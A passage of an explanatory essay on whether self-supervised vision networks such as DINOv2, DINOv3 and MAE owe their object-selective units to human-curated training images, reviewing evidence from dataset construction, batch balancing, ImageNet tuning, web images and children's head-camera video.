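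Of DINOv2's 142 million training images, about 112 million (79%) come from ImageNet-22k or were retrieved from the web for their similarity to images in the two versions of ImageNet. Many of the others resemble images in datasets of pets, cars, aircraft, birds or food. Another million resemble the photographs in ADE20K, which is part of Broden. DINOv2 was therefore trained partly on images chosen because they resembled the ones researchers later used to look for its detectors.

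Siméoni and colleagues relied less on existing datasets for DINOv3. They started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and grouped them by their DINOv2 vectors, at five levels ranging from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones. Balanced sampling across these clusters gave them 1.689 billion images. They added web images similar to those in selected datasets, and some datasets in full, including ImageNet.

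About one in ten of DINOv3's training batches consisted only of standard ImageNet photographs. With 4,096 images per batch, the network processed each of these photographs about 320 times in its first million steps, but processed an average image in the large collection about twice at most. ImageNet therefore made up a much larger share of DINOv3's training than of its images.

*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a collection of 161 million images that still relies on existing datasets. About 143 million are web images retrieved for their similarity to such datasets, and most of the rest come from ImageNet.

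None of these retrieval methods used category labels or captions. Human categories influenced which subjects appeared in the training images and how often, but not what the networks had to predict.

### Crops of a centred object

Purushwalkam and Gupta argue that contrastive methods, which match crops of an image as DINO does, learn useful object features only if both crops show the same object. Two crops of a centred photograph of a dog usually both show the dog, but in a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a chair and the other a table. Matching those crops trains the network to ignore the difference between the two objects.

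To test this, they trained the contrastive method MoCo v2 on three collections of similar size: 118,000 whole scenes from COCO, 118,000 single objects cropped from COCO, and a random tenth of ImageNet. They then trained simple classifiers on the features and tested them on photographs from the PASCAL dataset. This table gives the average precision, with a maximum of 100:

| Training images | Whole PASCAL photographs | Single objects cropped from PASCAL |
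|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cropped from COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

The network trained on scenes did best on whole photographs, where it helps to know which things usually appear together. It did worst on single objects, which fits the argument. However, cropping could also explain some of this result, because cropped test images look more like cropped training images. When the researchers used whole photographs that contained either a chair or a table but not both, the advantage of training on single objects shrank from 3.4 points to 1.3.

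Purushwalkam and Gupta conclude that these methods succeed because ImageNet's objects are centred. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the network trained on scenes performed only slightly worse. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) reports that MoCo works well on photographs of both centred objects and scenes. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that crops around objects gave significantly better results than crops of scenes. Both findings can be true if centred objects help a network but are not essential.

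MAE doesn't match crops, so this bias cannot explain its object units. But it learned from the same centred photographs, and it had fewer distinct concepts than DINOv2.

### Groups of equal size

Most methods that match crops need a safeguard against collapse, in which the network gives every image the same output. Assran and colleagues prove that in several methods this safeguard favours features that divide the images into groups of roughly equal size. SwAV, a method that sorts the images in each batch into $K$ groups, makes this an explicit rule:

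$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{nk} = \frac{N}{K} \quad \text{for every group } k$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the batch, and $p_{nk}$ is the degree to which image $n$ belongs to group $k$. DINOv2 and DINOv3 use this balancing procedure from SwAV.

Sorting images into groups of equal size suits ImageNet, whose categories are about equal in size. If 90% of a collection showed dogs, the same rule would push the network to split the dogs into many groups, perhaps by background or colour, and to combine rarer things into shared groups.

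Assran and colleagues tested how much the balance matters by training networks on ImageNet with balanced or unbalanced batches. Balanced batches contained equal numbers of photographs from 960 categories, while unbalanced ones drew on only two or eight. In both cases, each photograph was equally likely to appear over the whole of training. Unbalanced batches lowered ImageNet accuracy by 11.2 percentage points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg, which all compare altered views of an image. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points for MAE and 0.8 for data2vec, which have no step that favours equal groups.

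This is good evidence that some self-supervised methods learn categories better when people have balanced the categories in the training images. Not all learning without labels has this problem, since MAE was almost unaffected. But batches with two categories are far more extreme than an ordinary web collection, and the experiment measured accuracy, not which units formed.

### Tuning on ImageNet accuracy

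Labels can also influence a network through its settings. Oquab and colleagues write that researchers developed most self-supervised methods using ImageNet accuracy as a "debugging signal". They did the same when they turned an earlier method, iBOT, into DINOv2, measuring ImageNet accuracy after each of ten changes. Accuracy, measured by a vote among the most similar training images, rose from 74.5% to 82.0%.

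Labels therefore have a real but narrow influence on the network. Ten decisions to keep or drop a change can carry at most ten bits from the labels to the network. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about ten bits, and a supervised network receives one such label for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. The researchers surely tried more settings than they reported, but even thousands of decisions could not carry enough information to describe a dog's head. Tuning could still favour object features in general over textures, because a single setting affects every unit in the network.

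### Web images not selected by category

Choosing web images at random removes the influence of category names on the collection. SEER was an early large project that did this. Its second version, a 10-billion-parameter network, learned from 2 billion Instagram images. Oquab and colleagues list its ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier as 79.8%. A far smaller DINO network trained on ImageNet's own photographs reached 79.2%, and the largest DINOv2 network reached 86.5%. These networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of image selection.

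Oquab and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison. They trained the same large transformer for the same number of steps on ImageNet-22k, on 142 million random images from their web pool, and on DINOv2's 142 million selected images. They tested each network by training a linear layer on its features:

| Test | ImageNet-22k | Random web images | Selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories (accuracy) | 85.9% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
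| Plant and animal species (accuracy) | 81.1% | 68.0% | 82.3% |
| Scenes from Places (accuracy) | 67.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| Outlining objects in ADE20K (average IoU) | 46.6% | 48.5% | 47.7% |

Selecting the training images mattered a great deal for telling species apart, much less for ImageNet's categories, and hardly at all for scenes. The network trained on random images was the best at outlining objects, even though the selected collection included a million images chosen to resemble ADE20K. Siméoni and colleagues found a similar contrast with DINOv3's Instagram pool. In shorter training runs, using their final mixture instead of unselected images raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 87.0% on species.

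In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 2 billion web images using the DINOv2 and MAE methods. At 5 billion parameters or more, the DINOv2 networks answered questions about pictures better on average than CLIP networks of the same size trained on the same images with their captions. Networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs did worse and did not improve with size.

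These images, however, came from MetaCLIP, a collection that follows CLIP's method of searching for captions that contain words from a list, so they were not a random sample of the web. The networks never received the captions, but their training images were chosen partly by the words in them.

All these results concern accuracy, not single units. The 2011 autoencoder provides some evidence about single units, because it developed face and cat units from YouTube frames that nobody had sorted by category.

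### Single units in networks trained on video

Purushwalkam and Gupta also measured single units, using objects from 12 categories, each cropped from its photograph. For each category, they set every unit's threshold so that the unit fired on as many images in total as the category contained, then picked the ten units that fired most consistently on that category. The score is roughly the share of the category's images on which these units fired. Because of the threshold, it is also roughly the share of the units' responses that were to the right category. A unit that fired at random would score about 8% at most.

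One study compared ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on 118,000 frames from a video collection made for testing object-tracking programs. In one version, a program that used no labels proposed regions in each frame and followed them through the video, and the network learned to match views of the same region at different times.

| Training | Unit score | Average precision on single PASCAL objects |
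|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 66.1% | 90.1 |
| ImageNet, MoCo v2 | 62.5% | 90.0 |
| A tenth of ImageNet, MoCo v2 | 46.2% | 73.9 |
| Video frames, MoCo v2 | 43.8% | 70.9 |
| Video frames with tracked regions | 48.8% | 75.9 |

The first two networks learned from the same photographs, and labels raised the unit score by less than four points. With about the same number of images, ordinary video frames did almost as well as ImageNet, and tracked regions did slightly better. Centred photographs provide two views of the same object, and following something through a video seems to provide much of the same benefit.

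The test was fairly easy, since it had only 12 categories and no background scenes. The researchers also chose the best units using the same images they scored them on, and they counted low responses to a category as well as high ones as signs of selectivity. People had chosen the videos for tracking, so the frames probably show clear objects more often than ordinary video does. The scores are still some of the best available evidence that category-selective units depend only weakly on labels and on ImageNet's particular photographs.

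### Head-camera video from children

Footage from a camera on a child's head is less like ImageNet. The SAYCam dataset contains nearly 500 hours of video from three children, recorded for one or two hours a week from about 6 to 32 months of age. Many frames are blurred or cluttered, and the same rooms and toys appear repeatedly.

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, divided each child's video into episodes of 288 seconds and trained a convolutional network to predict which episode a frame came from. To do this well, the network has to represent things that change slowly, such as the room and the objects in it. A linear classifier using its features could then recognise everyday categories in the child's surroundings, sometimes better than one using features from a network trained on ImageNet.

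The results for single units were weaker. Orhan and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for one of 26 categories:

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to its preferred category, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average response to the others. A unit that responds three times as strongly to its preferred category as to the others scores 0.5. Most units had low scores, although selectivity increased towards the output. The researchers also show a few units that were highly selective for car seats, computers and floors. The network evidently held most of its information about categories in combinations of units.

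Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on the same footage using three methods, including DINO and MAE. They compared each network's performance on nine tests with that of a DINO network trained on all of ImageNet. DINO networks trained on a single child's video averaged 65 to 70% of the ImageNet network's performance, about the same as one trained on a tenth of ImageNet (70%). An untrained network reached 19%.

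Attention maps from the child-trained networks followed objects less closely and included more of the background. Networks trained on small random samples of ImageNet also focused less on objects, even though those photographs are just as centred as the full set, so a lack of centred photographs may not explain the difference. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network has to be trained on objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate objects from backgrounds. If so, a child's video produces less object-focused attention mainly because it lacks variety, rather than because nobody sorted it by category.

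Treating video as a set of still images may also limit what these networks learn. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that models trained on video learned more accurate and robust representations of objects than image models trained on the same footage.

Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked for nameable units in two networks trained on one child's video. One used DINO, and the other, CVCL, learned to match frames to what adults were saying to the child at the time. The researchers named the units with CLIP-Dissect and counted how many of the 200 object classes in a set of photographs appeared among the names. Networks trained on ImageNet or captioned web images covered more than half of the classes, and CVCL covered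 slightly less than half. But CVCL with random weights covered about 28%, so many of the names must be spurious.

In a second, harder test, Ke and colleagues took the unit that best matched each object's name, showed the network four photographs and chose the one that activated the unit most. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| DINO, one child's video | 77.7% |
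| CVCL, the same video with speech | 77.8% |
| ResNeXt-50, ImageNet | 91.9% |
| CLIP, captioned web images | 89.8% |

The scores are probably too high, because the test covered only objects for which a network had a unit with the right name, and the researchers had named the units using the same collection of photographs as the test. Even so, single units in the DINO network could pick out named objects after the network had learned from one child's surroundings without any words, and adding speech made almost no difference.

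The networks trained on ImageNet and web images did better, but they had both far more varied pictures and human labels or captions. Ke and colleagues also found fewer object and scene concepts in CVCL's later layers than in the ImageNet network's, while the early layers had similar numbers of colours and textures. They counted concepts only in the version trained with speech, so the count cannot separate the effect of labels from that of variety.

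### What selecting images does not tell a network

Some human choices remain even in these experiments. Photographers usually point the camera at something, so even unsorted web images favour clear subjects. Adults fill a child's home with toys and furniture, most of which have names, and the child turns towards whatever is interesting. Orhan and Lake acknowledge that the child has already partly structured the visual stream their networks learn from. The researchers also chose the crops and colour distortions, and in the 2020 study they picked the best network by its accuracy on labelled images. No experiment has tested images entirely free of human influence, and such images are hard to imagine.

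Selecting images for a network is different from labelling them. A collection of dog photographs does not mark which pixels belong to the dog, where its head ends or which patch shows an ear. DINO's loss compares crops of one image at a time, so it contains no information about whether two photographs show the same kind of animal. The network has to find these regularities in the pictures. Selection gives the network many dogs to learn from, but it doesn't explain how a unit comes to respond to a dog's head and not to its legs.

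The objection is therefore stronger for whole objects than for parts. Centred photographs make it easier to separate an object from its background, because most crops include some of the object, but they help much less with dividing the object into parts. And the people who collected ImageNet's dog photographs searched for breeds, not snouts or ears.

The selection of training photographs could explain why both DINO and a classifier represent dogs so well. It cannot explain why DINO groups patches by body part more strongly than the classifier does, because both networks learned from the same photographs.
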